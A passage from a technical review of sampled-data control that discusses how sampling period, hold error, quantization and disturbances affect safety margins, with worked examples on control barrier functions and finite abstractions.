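| 0.405 | 1.00 | 2 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.08 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.43 | none |
| 0.693 | 0 | 0 | none |

The margin δ shrinks towards zero as the sampling period gets shorter, even though the controller handles disturbances just as well. Someone who computed δ = 0.21 at a period of 0.1 and used the same value at a period of 0.01 would conclude that the system tolerates a sum of about 21, when the true limit is 2.

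The Lipschitz bound starts from the same room of 2 at the edge and subtracts the staleness of the held input. That input differs from −3x by 3|x − x₀|. The system's own speed is at most 4, and the disturbance and the error add up to q, so the staleness is at most 3τ(4 + q). Requiring q + 3τ(4 + q) ≤ 2 gives

q ≤ (2 − 12τ)/(1 + 3τ).

The general formula at the start of this section gives an even lower tolerance. For the continuous controller, whose margin is δ = 1 − e^{−2τ}, it allows errors of up to 0.44 at a period of 0.1 and no error at periods beyond about 0.13.

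Both bounds are loose because they combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose the sampling period is 0.1, the state starts at 0.9, and a push of 2 drives it outwards. The controller almost cancels the push, so the state moves only to 0.92, and the held input differs by 0.06 from what the controller would now apply. The Lipschitz bound allows for a difference of 1.8. If the state instead starts at 1 and a push of 2 drives it inwards to 0.58, the difference grows to 1.26, but the state is then far from the edge and the error in the held input pushes it further inwards.

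The exact limit applies only to this controller, and one designed for the longer period can tolerate a larger sum. With a gain k in place of 3, the largest tolerable sum is the smaller of k − 1 and 2/φ − (k − 1). At a period of 0.5, lowering the gain from 3 to 2.54 raises this limit from 1.08 to 1.54. No controller that holds its input between readings can tolerate more at that period, because the disturbance alone spreads the next reading over an interval of length 2φq, which must fit within the safe set's length of 2. At τ = 0.693, the largest tolerable sum is 0 with the original gain and 1 with a gain of 2.

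A higher gain does not always allow a longer sampling period. Suppose the system has to tolerate a sum of 1. With a gain below 2, it cannot do so at any period. A gain of 2 permits periods up to 0.69, a gain of 5 up to 0.34 and a gain of 10 up to 0.18. *A Sliced Learning Framework for Online Disturbance Identification* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a quadrotor whose controller learns to counteract disturbances in flight. The allowable period shrinks when the controller corrects deviations too slowly, because it then does little to counter sampling errors. The period can also shrink when the controller corrects deviations very fast.

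### The longest usable period

Control engineers have studied a closely related question for decades, usually about stability rather than staying in a safe set. They often use a method called emulation, which means designing a controller as if it acted continuously and then running it on a computer with a short enough sampling period. *On the stability of nonlinear sampled-data systems and their continuous-time limits* (2022) explains the alternative, which is to design the controller directly for a discrete-time model of the system.

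In *Computer Control*, Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén approximate a continuous controller for a disk drive's arm with a sampled one. With time scaled so that the controller's speed parameter is 1, the two behave almost identically at sampling periods below 0.1. At 0.3 the sampled version overshoots slightly more and takes a little longer to settle, and at 1.4 it is unstable. Yet a controller of the same structure, designed for a period of 1.4, brings the arm to its target in two samples, and its maximum input is no larger than the continuous controller's.

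For emulation, much of the theory proves only that some sufficiently short period works. Di Ferdinando, Pepe and Di Gennaro (2022), in *On Robustification of Sampled-Data Dynamic Output-Feedback Stabilizers for Control-Affine Nonlinear Systems*, prove this for a class of nonlinear systems with bounded disturbances at the actuator and bounded measurement errors. Such a theorem doesn't give a value for the period, which an engineer needs to choose a processor.

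Nešić, Teel and Carnevale (2009), in *Explicit computation of the sampling period in emulation of controllers*, derived one. Their formula uses two constants that describe the sample-and-hold error e, or hold error for short:

- L_e limits how fast the hold error feeds its own growth. While the input is held, |e| grows no faster than L_e|e| + H(x), where H(x) is the part due to the motion of the state.
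- γ limits how strongly the hold error disturbs the state. If the integral of |e|² over time is 1, the integral of the resulting H(x)² is at most γ², apart from the effect of the starting state.

Each effect feeds the other: motion of the state creates hold error, and hold error sets the state in motion. If γ is larger than L_e, the system is stable for every period below

T = arccos(L_e/γ) / √(γ² − L_e²).

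If γ equals L_e, the limit is 1/L_e. If γ is smaller than L_e, the inverse hyperbolic cosine of L_e/γ replaces the arccosine, and the difference under the root becomes L_e² − γ².

The proof keeps track of a single quantity that has to fall over time. It consists of a measure of the state's distance from equilibrium plus a weighted square of the hold error. The weight p decreases during each period according to

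ṗ = −2L_e·p − γ(p² + 1),

and this decrease is just fast enough to offset the harm that the hold error does. At the next reading the hold error drops to zero, so the weight can return to its starting value without increasing the total. T is the time that the weight needs to fall from an arbitrarily large value to zero. If the next reading arrives earlier, the total keeps falling.

In the scalar example, the equations without disturbance are ẋ = −2x − 3e and ė = 2x + 3e. Both constants equal 3, so the formula guarantees stability for periods below 1/3. The true limit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, about twice as long. The Lipschitz bound is 0.167, but it is for safety rather than stability, so the two bounds are not strictly comparable.

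Nešić and colleagues tested the formula on a nonlinear system with two state variables and uncertain coefficients. For this system, L_e = 2 and γ ≈ 3.09, which gives a limit of 0.368 s. Two earlier bounds gave 0.09 and 0.143 s, while simulations remained stable for sampling periods τ up to about 1 s. The guarantee cannot extend beyond 1 s, because the nonlinear terms vanish close to the equilibrium and the controlled variable is multiplied by 1 − 2τ in each period, so its magnitude grows once τ exceeds 1 s.

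The formula assumes there are no disturbances and ignores the time the computer needs to calculate the input. The later paper *A characterization of integral input-to-state stability for hybrid systems* (2016) proves that the same limit also preserves a weaker property when there are disturbances. Under this property, the state's size stays below the sum of two terms, one that depends on the starting point and fades over time, and one that depends on the accumulated disturbance. This does not guarantee that the state stays in a given safe set, because the disturbance term may be larger than the set allows. *Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems* (2020) adapts the limit to control loops that lose some of their samples.

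Other methods don't need a model. In *Data-driven analysis and controller design for discrete-time systems under aperiodic sampling*, Wildhagen, Berberich and colleagues (2021) estimate the longest stable interval from a single noisy recording of states and inputs. Their method can also search for a controller that makes this interval long.

*Event-triggered control of nonlinear systems from data* (2025) considers controllers that take a new sample only when the hold error reaches a fraction σ of a measure of the current state. The time between samples is then never shorter than

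σ / (ω(1 + σ)),

where ω is a constant computed from data. A design that tolerates a larger relative error can wait longer between samples, but the gain levels off, because the guaranteed time never exceeds 1/ω.

Results on funnel control are closer to a safety specification. A funnel controller keeps the error, the difference between a system's output and its target, inside a band whose width the designer chooses in advance. It reacts more strongly as the error approaches the edge of the band. *Funnel control* (2023), a survey, reports that a version that holds its input constant between readings keeps the error inside the band at all times if the sampling period is below a threshold that depends on the system, the target and the band.

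*Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) gives an explicit maximum sampling period for a funnel controller of this kind and a bound on its input. The maximum can be longer while the target is constant than while it moves between values, so a controller could sample quickly during the move and more slowly afterwards.

As the sampling period grows, performance can deteriorate before the safety guarantee fails, so a check for safety alone can miss the deterioration. *Learning-based Funnel-MPC for output-constrained nonlinear systems* (2019) simulates a mass mounted on a car, with a funnel controller that holds its input constant between samples. At a period of 1/300, the error left the allowed band. At 1/500 it stayed inside, but the controller used a much wider range of inputs, and at 1/600 the controller performed like the continuous version. In another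 configuration, a period of 1/700 kept the error inside the band but made the input oscillate at times, and only 1/1200 restored the original performance.

### What fast sampling costs

Because controllers and measurements are inexact, practical guidelines recommend sampling well below the fastest possible rate. *M16.4. Performance of Digital Control Systems* recommends a sampling period below a tenth of the process's dominant time constant, which is roughly the time the process takes to respond to a change. According to the same source, many industrial systems sample several times per second, which suits flow control but is much faster than most other loops need.

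The most obvious drawback of a shorter sampling period is that the controller has less time to finish its calculation before the next reading. In lecture slides on digital control, Melchiorri weighs the loss of performance at long periods against the need for computing power, fast signal conversion and numerical precision at short ones.

A larger neural network may imitate the original controller more closely, but it takes longer to evaluate, which can lengthen the sampling period. In the two-car example with r = 1, lengthening the period from 0.10 to 0.11 s lowers the tolerated controller error by about 0.034 m/s². If the network's evaluation time determines the period, a network that takes 10 ms longer is worthwhile only if it reduces the controller error by more than that.

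Sometimes the hardware fixes the sampling period. In *The Effectiveness of Sliding Mode Control for Robust Vision Stabilization* (2026), the camera delivers 60 images per second, so the period is 16.7 ms, and the designers fit the controller to it. The default derivative gain of a comparison controller was five times the limit for this period, and that controller diverged.

*Discrete time and digital control systems* warns that very rapid sampling can amplify measurement noise, particularly when the controller differentiates a signal. Suppose a sensor measures the gap between the two cars to within 1 cm, and the controller subtracts successive readings and divides by the sampling period to estimate how fast the gap is changing. With a period of 0.5 s, the sensor error changes this estimate by at most 0.04 m/s, but with a period of 0.01 s it can change it by up to 2 m/s. A controller that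 changes its braking by 0.5 m/s² for each metre per second would then be wrong by up to 1 m/s², more than the margin in the earlier calculation could absorb. Averaging over several readings reduces the noise but makes the estimate older, which offsets part of the benefit of fast sampling.

Rounding also limits the benefit of faster sampling. According to *Adaptive Control* (2024), the converter that turns a computed input into a physical signal often has only 12 bits, or 4,096 levels. The rounding error is at most half the gap between levels and counts towards ε. If the levels cover accelerations from −3 to 3 m/s², they are about 0.0015 m/s² apart. In the two-car example, the original controller changes its input by at most 2.5τ in one period. When τ is below about 0.6 milliseconds, this change is smaller than the gap between levels, so sampling even faster hardly makes the input more up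 to date.

A controller needs more digits of precision when its sampling period is shorter. For example, a filter whose stored value should decay with a time constant of 1 s multiplies that value by 0.905 at each step if the period is 0.1 s. If the period is 1 ms, the factor is 0.9990, which a processor that keeps eight binary digits after the point rounds to 1, so the value never decays. *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants* (2016) notes that rounding a controller's coefficients can affect stability, and avoids the problem by searching only among coefficients that the processor can represent exactly.

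*A many-channel FPGA control system* (2023) describes the same difficulty in a controller built on a programmable chip. Its inputs and outputs have 16 bits, but its filters run much faster than the motion they control and need 41 bits internally. A straightforward design would have needed 56-bit coefficients, too long for the chip to process reliably at 100 million samples per second. Even with 41 bits, the decay stopped once each step became smaller than the last digit, so the designers made the filter always move by at least one unit of that digit.

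*Sampling and Quantization-Aware Control Barrier Functions* (Niu, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) bounds the effects of sampling, rounding the measured state and the controller's finite precision, then tightens the safety condition to allow for all three. Shortening the sampling period reduces only the effect of sampling.

Short sampling periods can harm learned controllers even during training. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, estimates the total reward that follows each action in each state. If the controller holds an action for only a millisecond, the choice barely affects the total, so the estimates for good and bad actions become nearly equal. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that the difference vanishes as the period approaches zero. In its experiments, standard methods performed worse as the period changed, while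 a method designed to have a continuous-time limit was much more robust. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to formulate the learning problem in continuous time and choose a period only when implementing the result.

### Periods at which control is lost

Some systems cannot be fully controlled at certain isolated sampling periods, even though both shorter and longer periods work. This happens when the sampling coincides with the system's own oscillation. In a linear system ẋ = Ax + Bu, the real part of an eigenvalue of the matrix A gives a rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part gives a speed of oscillation. *Controllability of Networked Sampled-data Systems* (Yang, Wang and Wang, 2022) calls a sampling period τ pathological if two eigenvalues differ by exactly 2kπi/τ for some nonzero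 whole number k. At such a period, a controller that holds its input constant between samples may be unable to steer the system to every state, even if a continuous controller could.

One of their examples uses components that follow

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₂.

The eigenvalues are 1 + i and 1 − i, so the state spirals outwards and completes half a turn in time π. With a sampling period of π, the state at the next reading is −23.1 times the present state, plus a displacement from the held input. This displacement always changes x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, so the difference x₁ − x₂ is multiplied by −23.1 every period, whatever the controller does. No bounded safe set can therefore be invariant, and the margin is zero for every controller.

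At a slightly different period the controller can influence both directions again, but only weakly. Inputs in two successive periods push the state in directions that differ by τ radians. At τ = 3 these directions lie within about 8 degrees of a common line, so the controller needs large, opposing inputs to correct a deviation across that line. At τ = π/2 the directions are perpendicular. *Questions of controllability and observability for nonuniformly sampled discrete systems* (2010) treats controllability as a matter of degree, with perpendicular directions as the best case.

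These periods are easy to avoid when the model is known. *A Joint Criterion for Reachability and Observability of Nonuniformly Sampled Discrete Systems* (2010) shows that for an oscillating system with two state variables, only isolated points in time are ruled out as the next sampling instant. The shortest pathological period is 2π divided by the largest difference between the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues, so any shorter period avoids the problem. Systems whose eigenvalues are all real, such as the two cars and the scalar example, have no pathological periods.

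## How can safety be guaranteed between samples?

A robot drives at 1 m/s in a straight line, and its controller reads its position once per second. A round pillar with a radius of 0.5 m stands in the way. If the pillar's centre is at (0, 0), the readings might be (−1.5, 0.2), (−0.5, 0.2), (0.5, 0.2) and (1.5, 0.2). All four points lie outside the pillar, and the closest two are 0.54 m from its centre. But halfway between those two readings, the path passes 0.2 m from the centre, so the robot hits the pillar.

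The two-car example had a smaller violation of the same kind. Apart from the disturbance, the surplus s = D − 1.8v follows a parabola with second derivative −u while the follower holds its acceleration u. A parabola with second derivative c that is zero at two successive readings falls to cτ²/8 below zero between them. Under full braking with a period of 0.5 s, that is 9.4 cm. If the check at the readings covers every disturbance, the surplus never falls further below zero than this.

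### Shrinking the safe set

The simplest remedy is to demand more room at the readings. Liu proves that if every sampled state is at least

(M + w̄)τ/2

inside the edge of the safe set, the state is safe at all times.

The factor of one half comes from measuring the distance to the nearer reading. Every moment between two readings is at most τ/2 from one of them, and the state moves no faster than M + w̄, so it is always within (M + w̄)τ/2 of a sampled state. The later reading can be used because the check covers it too. Measuring from the previous reading alone would double the shrinkage.

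The robot has M = 1 and no disturbance, so its readings must be at least 0.5 m from the pillar's surface, which rules out the path above. This margin would be necessary only if the robot could drive straight at the pillar for half a second and straight back for the other half, which a robot that holds its input for the whole second cannot do.

For the two cars, the shrinkage adds 4.2 m of following distance to prevent a violation of at most 9.4 cm. With M = 5, w̄ = 1 and τ = 0.5 s, the gap and the speed each need a margin of 1.5, so the surplus must be at least 1.5 + 1.8 × 1.5 = 4.2 m at every reading.

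The method makes up for this by being general, since it needs only the speed bound and the disturbance rate. Liu also proves it for more complex requirements, such as reaching one region and then staying in another, by shrinking every region in the requirement. Liu uses the method as one step in proving when a search for a sampled controller must succeed. In Liu's car model, a period of 0.2 and a disturbance rate of 0.1 give a shrinkage of 0.17. The published example lists a shrinkage of 0.02 for this period, but the formula gives that value only for a period of about 0.02.

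### Barrier functions

Shrinking the set demands the same room from a state that is moving away from the edge as from one that is heading towards it. A barrier function takes the direction of motion into account. It is a function h of the state that is nonnegative exactly on the safe set, so the system is safe as long as h does not fall below zero. The controller has to choose inputs that satisfy

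ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, h may not decrease at all. Further inside it may decrease, and the larger h is, the faster. A common choice is α(h) = ah with a constant decay rate a. Then h shrinks no faster than e^{−at} and never becomes negative.

Engineers often build this condition into a safety filter. At each reading, another controller proposes an input, and the filter replaces it with the closest input that satisfies the condition. The proposal can come from a neural network, even a poorly trained one, because the safety proof depends only on the filtered input.

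For the two cars, the surplus can serve as the barrier function. With a = 1 per second and the worst disturbance, the condition is

v₀ − v − w̄ − 1.8u ≥ −(D − 1.8v).

At 22 m/s with no surplus, the follower must brake at 1.67 m/s² or more. With a surplus of 4 m, it may accelerate at up to 0.56 m/s².

The proof assumes that the condition holds at every moment, but a filter on a computer enforces it only at the readings. To cover the time until the next reading, one can add a margin term ν to the condition at the reading:

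ḣ ≥ −α(h) + ν,

where ḣ now stands for the rate of change without disturbance.

A Lipschitz constant shows how large ν has to be. Until the next reading, the state stays within (M + w̄)τ of the last one. Let K_h be a Lipschitz constant of the sum ḣ + α(h) as a function of the state, for every fixed input. This sum then falls by at most K_h(M + w̄)τ during the period. The disturbance also acts on h directly and lowers its rate of change by at most Gw̄, where G measures how strongly h responds to it. The barrier condition therefore holds throughout the period if

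ν = K_h(M + w̄)τ + Gw̄.

For the two cars, G = 1 and K_h = 1 + 2.8a. With a = 1 and a period of 0.1 s, the first term is 2.28 m/s. At 22 m/s with no surplus, this term raises the required braking from 1.67 to 2.93 m/s², just below the limit of 3 m/s². At 23 m/s, the required braking would be 3.49 m/s², which exceeds the limit.

The margin term also keeps the car away from the edge, because the filter forces the surplus to grow whenever it is below 2.28 m. A higher decay rate a reduces this distance, but K_h rises with a, so the distance never falls below 1.68 m. Liu's shrinkage requires 0.84 m at the same period, half that minimum, because the barrier argument measures from the previous reading alone. In return for the larger distance, the filter needs no advance proof that the next reading will be safe, since its condition at the present reading already ensures that.

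### Smaller margins

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, tried to reduce this margin. They started from an earlier margin, developed for robotic hands, which bounds the state's movement between readings by an expression that grows exponentially with the sampling period τ. Since the state cannot move faster than M, they replaced that expression with Mτ, the farthest the state can move in one period.

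Breeden and colleagues next replaced the global margin with a local one. A global margin uses the largest Lipschitz constant and the highest speed anywhere in the safe set. A local margin considers only the states that the system can reach before the next reading, so it is small wherever the system is slow or the barrier function is nearly flat, but the filter has to recompute it at every reading. One of their versions uses no Lipschitz constants and directly computes the largest possible fall of ḣ + α(h) over the reachable states.

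The largest improvement comes from a different proof. It no longer requires the barrier condition to hold between readings, only that h stays nonnegative. Let c bound how fast ḣ can fall while the controller holds its input. After a time t, the rate of change is at least ḣ(0) − ct, so

h(t) ≥ h(0) + ḣ(0)t − ct²/2.

Suppose the controller chose an input with ḣ(0) ≥ −ah(0) + cτ/2. Substituting this gives

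h(t) ≥ (1 − at)h(0) + ct(τ − t)/2.

The last term is nonnegative throughout the period, and the first is too if aτ ≤ 1. The margin term is therefore only cτ/2. Breeden and colleagues prove that this term is at most half the corresponding Lipschitz margin.

With the highest permitted decay rate, a = 1/τ, the filter forces h to grow only when h is below cτ²/2. Halving the period therefore cuts this distance from the edge to a quarter, whereas with the Lipschitz margins the distance only halves.

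In the two-car example, ḣ falls at a rate equal to the acceleration, so c = 3. At a period of 0.1 s, the second-order margin is 0.15 m/s, in addition to the 1 m/s margin for the disturbance. At 22 m/s with no surplus, the follower has to brake at 1.75 m/s² instead of 2.93 m/s². The filter forces the surplus to grow only when the surplus is below 1.5 cm.

Breeden and colleagues compared the margins on two simulated systems at a sampling period of 0.1. One was a unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled robot controlled by its speed and turning rate, which had to drive around an obstacle. The other was a spacecraft that had to turn an instrument without pointing it within 36 degrees of a bright object such as the sun. The table gives the global margins and the smallest distance from the edge, in units of h, that any choice of α can achieve.

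| Margin | Unicycle: ν | Unicycle: distance | Spacecraft: ν | Spacecraft: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, exponential in τ | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 14.2 | 9.8 |
| Lipschitz, proportional to τ | 570 | 0.54 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Largest fall, computed directly | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Second-order | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.12 | 0.013 |

At a period of 0.01, the unicycle's distance falls to 0.054 with the proportional Lipschitz margin and to 0.00013 with the second-order one.

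These differences determined whether the systems could complete their tasks. With any of the Lipschitz margins, even the local one, the unicycle turned away from its target. Among the global margins, only the second-order one let the spacecraft reach its target attitude. The unicycle passed through a corridor 0.3 units wide with either second-order margin, but it stopped at the entrance with the best of the others.

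How close a system can get to the forbidden region depends on the decay rate as well as on the margin ν. The spacecraft came closer with the global second-order margin than with the local Lipschitz margin, even though the local margin was smaller for much of the manoeuvre. The second-order proof permits a decay rate of 1/τ, ten times the rate in the other tests.

### Counting the held input as a disturbance

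A filter recomputes its input from the barrier condition at every reading. An engineer who already has a continuous controller that satisfies the condition can instead work out how much holding each input until the next reading weakens the safety guarantee. Bahati and colleagues do this by treating the sample-and-hold error as a disturbance. They use input-to-state safety, which means that a bounded disturbance can push the state out of the safe set only by an amount that depends on the disturbance's size.

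With the disturbance included, the staleness bound from the previous section is K_cont(M + w̄)τ. Let λ bound how strongly the input affects ḣ. In the worst case, the held input gives

ḣ ≥ −ah − λK_cont(M + w̄)τ.

When h has fallen to −λK_cont(M + w̄)τ/a, the right-hand side is zero and h cannot fall further. The two cars have λ = 1.8, so with K_cont = 0.5, a = 1 and a period of 0.1 s, the surplus can fall no more than 0.54 m below zero.

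In the same calculation, the error of a replacement controller adds ε to the staleness. An error of 0.1 m/s² raises the possible violation from 0.54 to 0.72 m.

To avoid a violation altogether, Bahati and colleagues add a term to the controller that pushes the input in the direction that increases h. For the cars, this means extra braking. At a period of 0.1 s, the held input can differ by up to 0.3 m/s² from what the controller would currently command, so slightly more than 0.3 m/s² of extra braking near the edge is enough. The method works only if the input affects h everywhere on the edge and the controller has not already reached its limits.

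Bahati and colleagues leave the longest safe sampling period out of their main theorem because its constants are hard to find in practice and the result is very conservative. They also give an event-triggered version, in which the controller takes a new reading only when the barrier condition is about to fail. This version avoids calculating the period, and they prove that it guarantees a minimum time between readings, but it requires continuous monitoring of the state.

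They tested both versions on a simulated cruise control. Without the extra term, a car that started on the edge of the safe set violated the rule at every sampling frequency shown. With the term, the car stayed safe once the frequency was high enough. The rule is unusual because it requires a gap of 1.8v², which is 347 m at the leading car's speed of 50 km/h. The simulation illustrates the theorem but gives little indication of the periods that a real cruise control needs.

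### Disturbances and measurement errors together

Real sensors also make errors, so the controller does not know exactly where the state was at the last reading. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, add the largest measurement error e to the distance that the state can travel. In the notation used here, the margin becomes

ν = K_h(e + (M + w̄)τ) + Gw̄.

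The printed lemma multiplies the disturbance by the gradient of h when it bounds this distance. The gradient should not be there, and it would make the bound too small wherever h is nearly flat.

They tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot that had to stay 5 m away from an obstacle's centre. The robot's inputs are its acceleration and turning rate, which affect its distance from the obstacle only through the second derivative, so the condition ḣ ≥ −ah does not contain them. The usual solution is to define a second function, h₁ = ḣ + ah, and apply the barrier condition to h₁. If h₁ stays nonnegative, then ḣ ≥ −ah at all times, so h stays nonnegative too.

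The controller took a reading every 0.1 s, with position errors of up to 0.5 m and disturbances of up to 0.3 m/s in each direction. The ordinary barrier method led to a collision, while the robust version avoided the obstacle in all 100 random runs. To reduce the margin, Oruganti and colleagues computed it from the states the robot could reach by the end of each period. Their software did not cover earlier moments in the period, so they checked numerically that the margin was largest at the end.

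The robot kept much further from the circle than necessary. The barrier function was the squared distance from the circle's centre minus 25, and its lowest value averaged 33.8 over the 100 runs, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary method without errors or disturbances. Oruganti and colleagues describe the difference as 32.6 m of lost space, but these values are in square metres. They correspond to the robot being about 2.7 m outside the 5 m circle at its closest, compared with 0.1 m for the ordinary method.

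Faster sampling would hardly have helped. The margin was 34.8 at a sampling period of 0.1 s and still 32.0 at 0.01 s. Almost all of it covered the measurement error and the disturbance, so a better position sensor would have reduced the margin far more than a faster computer.

### Predicting the next reading

Another approach is to calculate the state at the next reading and require h to be large enough there. The exact next state of a nonlinear system rarely has a formula, so Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, approximate it with Runge–Kutta formulas, which estimate the solution of a differential equation by evaluating f at a few points. As the sampling period gets shorter, the prediction error shrinks faster than the period does.

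Their guarantee, called practical safety, is that for every distance R, however small, the sampled states stay within R of the safe set if the sampling period is short enough. This does not cover the time between readings, but Liu's argument can. Without disturbances, the state is always within Mτ/2 of a reading, so it stays within R + Mτ/2 of the safe set.

Taylor and colleagues deliberately leave out the time between readings. They argue that the constants in inter-sample margins are hard to estimate, and that overestimates make a controller very cautious. Very fast sampling would reduce the caution, but it may be impractical and may excite vibrations or other effects missing from the model. They add that at high sampling rates, violations between readings may be too small to matter or even to detect. The two-car example supports this, since the largest dip falls from 9.4 cm at a period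 of 0.5 s to 4 mm at 0.1 s. The argument is weaker when the edge of the safe set is a wall and the designer has left no room in front of it.

The simulations covered eleven sampling periods from 0.05 to 0.5 s for an inverted pendulum and eleven from 0.01 to 0.1 s for a double pendulum. They used at least 500 starting states for each safe set, and each run lasted 10 seconds. Once the sampling period was short enough, shortening it further reduced the largest distance from the safe set.

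*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) also uses the state at the next reading, but adds a margin so that the guarantee holds at all times. Its condition contains no derivative of h, so it applies however many times h must be differentiated before the input appears. The safety rule can also involve the input itself.

Some input must still be able to satisfy the condition. If the two cars only had to keep a minimum gap, full braking for 0.1 s would change the gap at the next sample by 1.5 cm, while a follower at 25 m/s closes in by 50 cm. Near the minimum gap, no input could meet the condition. A usable rule has to take speed into account, as the headway rule does.

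### When no input satisfies the condition

A margin that is too large can leave the filter without any admissible input, and then the guarantee ends. Breeden and colleagues give a condition that excludes this for their second-order margin. Suppose that in every safe state some input achieves

ḣ ≥ −Γh + m

for fixed positive numbers Γ and m. With the decay rate a = 1/τ, an admissible input then exists for every period up to the smaller of 1/Γ and 2m/c. The number m is the reserve that the controller has left at the edge of the safe set.

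Suppose the follower in the two-car example never exceeds 23.4 m/s. Full braking then increases the surplus at 1 m/s or more even under the worst disturbance, so m = 1. Since Γ can be arbitrarily small, the limit on the period is 2m/c = 0.67 s. The Lipschitz margin with a = 1 leaves an admissible input only for periods up to 0.04 s, so a better proof may make a faster computer unnecessary.

Several requirements can still conflict. Shuo Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, study robots that must avoid obstacles and reach a target by a deadline. They expand h in a Taylor series over one period and bound the second-order term, which again gives a margin of cτ/2. Their strict version requires h at the next reading to be at least the value it would reach by exponential decay. Their relaxed version multiplies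 this minimum by a number ω between 0 and 1. The filter keeps ω close to 1 and lowers it only when it finds no admissible input. The minimum is never negative, so the relaxation does not weaken the safety guarantee. At ω = 0 the condition is the same as the second-order condition with a = 1/τ, apart from a slightly more cautious bound on the curvature.

Shuo Liu and colleagues tested a unicycle robot with a sampling period of 0.1 s, an obstacle between the start and the target, and a deadline of 5 s. With the ordinary barrier method, the robot cut across the obstacle when it initially headed straight for it or 15 degrees to the side. With the strict version, the robot never entered the obstacle, but the method ran out of admissible inputs, because of the safety condition at these headings and because of the deadline at wider ones. With the relaxed version, the robot reached the target from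 every tested heading and also completed a 22-second task with three obstacles and three targets. They do not prove that the relaxed version always has an admissible input.

All of these filters need a suitable barrier function. For physics described by polynomials, a computer can search for one with sum-of-squares programming, which proves that an expression is nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares. But the equations for robots that turn contain sines and cosines, which aren't polynomials. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) treats the sine and cosine of the heading as extra state variables whose squares add up to 1, which makes the equations polynomial without approximation. The usual alternative divides the headings into sectors and approximates the sine and cosine by straight lines in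 each.

The search produces a barrier function, a controller that proves it valid, and a decay rate that varies from state to state. This rate can be negative, which would force h to grow even deep inside the safe set. For use on a computer, Chaubey and colleagues replace it with a fixed rate a and add the second-order margin cτ/2. The fixed rate has to satisfy

a_min ≤ a ≤ 1/τ,

where a_min is an upper bound on the rate from the search. Below a_min, the filter could demand slower decay than the search has proved possible. Above 1/τ, the factor 1 − at in the second-order proof becomes negative before the next reading. The sampling period thus limits how fast the system may approach the edge, and if τ is longer than 1/a_min, no fixed rate works.

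Chaubey and colleagues simulated a vehicle and a small multirotor aircraft with a period of 0.05 s, which limits the rate a to 20 per second. The rate had to be at least 0.65 per second for the vehicle and 3.06 for the multirotor, so by this criterion alone the periods could be as long as 1.5 and 0.33 s. They chose a = 19.98 per second because a higher rate interferes less with the original controller while the system is far from the edge.

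In all 500 vehicle runs and 443 multirotor runs, the filter found an admissible input at every reading and the system avoided the obstacle. With the exact method, the vehicle reached its goal every time, usually passing about 1 mm from the obstacle. With 16 sectors, it usually stayed about 31 cm away and reached the goal in only 92 runs. The barrier function caused this difference, since both methods used the same period, decay rate and margin formula. The multirotor reached its goal in 386 runs with the exact method and 366 with sectors.

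A clearance of 1 mm leaves little room for anything the model omits. The simulations had no disturbances, and Chaubey and colleagues estimated the curvature bound c by numerical search instead of proving it. The filter also took a median of 2 to 9 ms to compute each input, and the margin does not cover this delay.

They also do not prove that an admissible input will exist at every future reading. One would exist if the controller from the search always satisfied the barrier condition with at least cτ/2 to spare. At the edge of the certified set, a higher decay rate cannot provide this reserve, because the term ah is zero there. The controller itself has to push the state inwards fast enough, and requiring this during the search makes the certified set smaller.

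## How large a disturbance can an existing controller tolerate?

An engineer who wants to replace a controller may know its sampling period but not its margin, which must then be computed from the existing guarantee. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) does this for controllers that a computer found by searching a finite model of the system. The method reuses the intermediate results of that search.

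### From a grid to a controller

A finite abstraction divides the allowed states into finitely many cells, with one more cell for everything outside, and permits only a short list of inputs. For each cell and input, the computer calculates a set that contains every state the system can reach in one period, from anywhere in the cell and under any modelled disturbance. The abstraction has a transition to every cell that this set touches. The set may also contain states the system can't reach, but the transitions still cover every move the real system can make. A controller that works in the abstraction therefore also works on the real system, at least at the times when the state is read.

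The predecessors of a set of cells are the pairs of a cell and an input whose transitions all end in that set. To find a safe controller, the computer starts with the set of all cells. In each round, it keeps only the predecessors of the current set that start in a safe cell, then drops every cell that has no input left. There are finitely many pairs, so eventually a round removes nothing. The controller may then use any input still paired with its current cell.

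The scalar system from the exact example, ẋ = x + u, shows this on a small grid. With a sampling period of τ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 and a held input, the next reading is

x(τ) = 1.5x + 0.5u.

Suppose the state is safe between −3 and 3. We divide this range into six cells of width 1 and allow the inputs −1.5, −1.2, 0, 1.2 and 1.5. The two halves are symmetric, so we only need to consider the positive cells.

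1. From the cell between 2 and 3, even the strongest inward input leads to states between 2.25 and 3.75. Some of these are unsafe, so the computer removes the cell.
2. From the cell between 1 and 2, the same input leads to states between 0.75 and 2.25. That was acceptable while the set reached up to 3, but it now ends at 2, so this cell goes too.
3. From the cell between 0 and 1, the input leads to states between −0.75 and 0.75. These lie inside the remaining set, from −1 to 1, and the search stops.

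The grid is coarse, and the result is conservative. A controller with these inputs could keep every state between −1.5 and 1.5 safe. Liu gives conditions under which a fine enough search must find a controller if one exists.

### The distance to the edge

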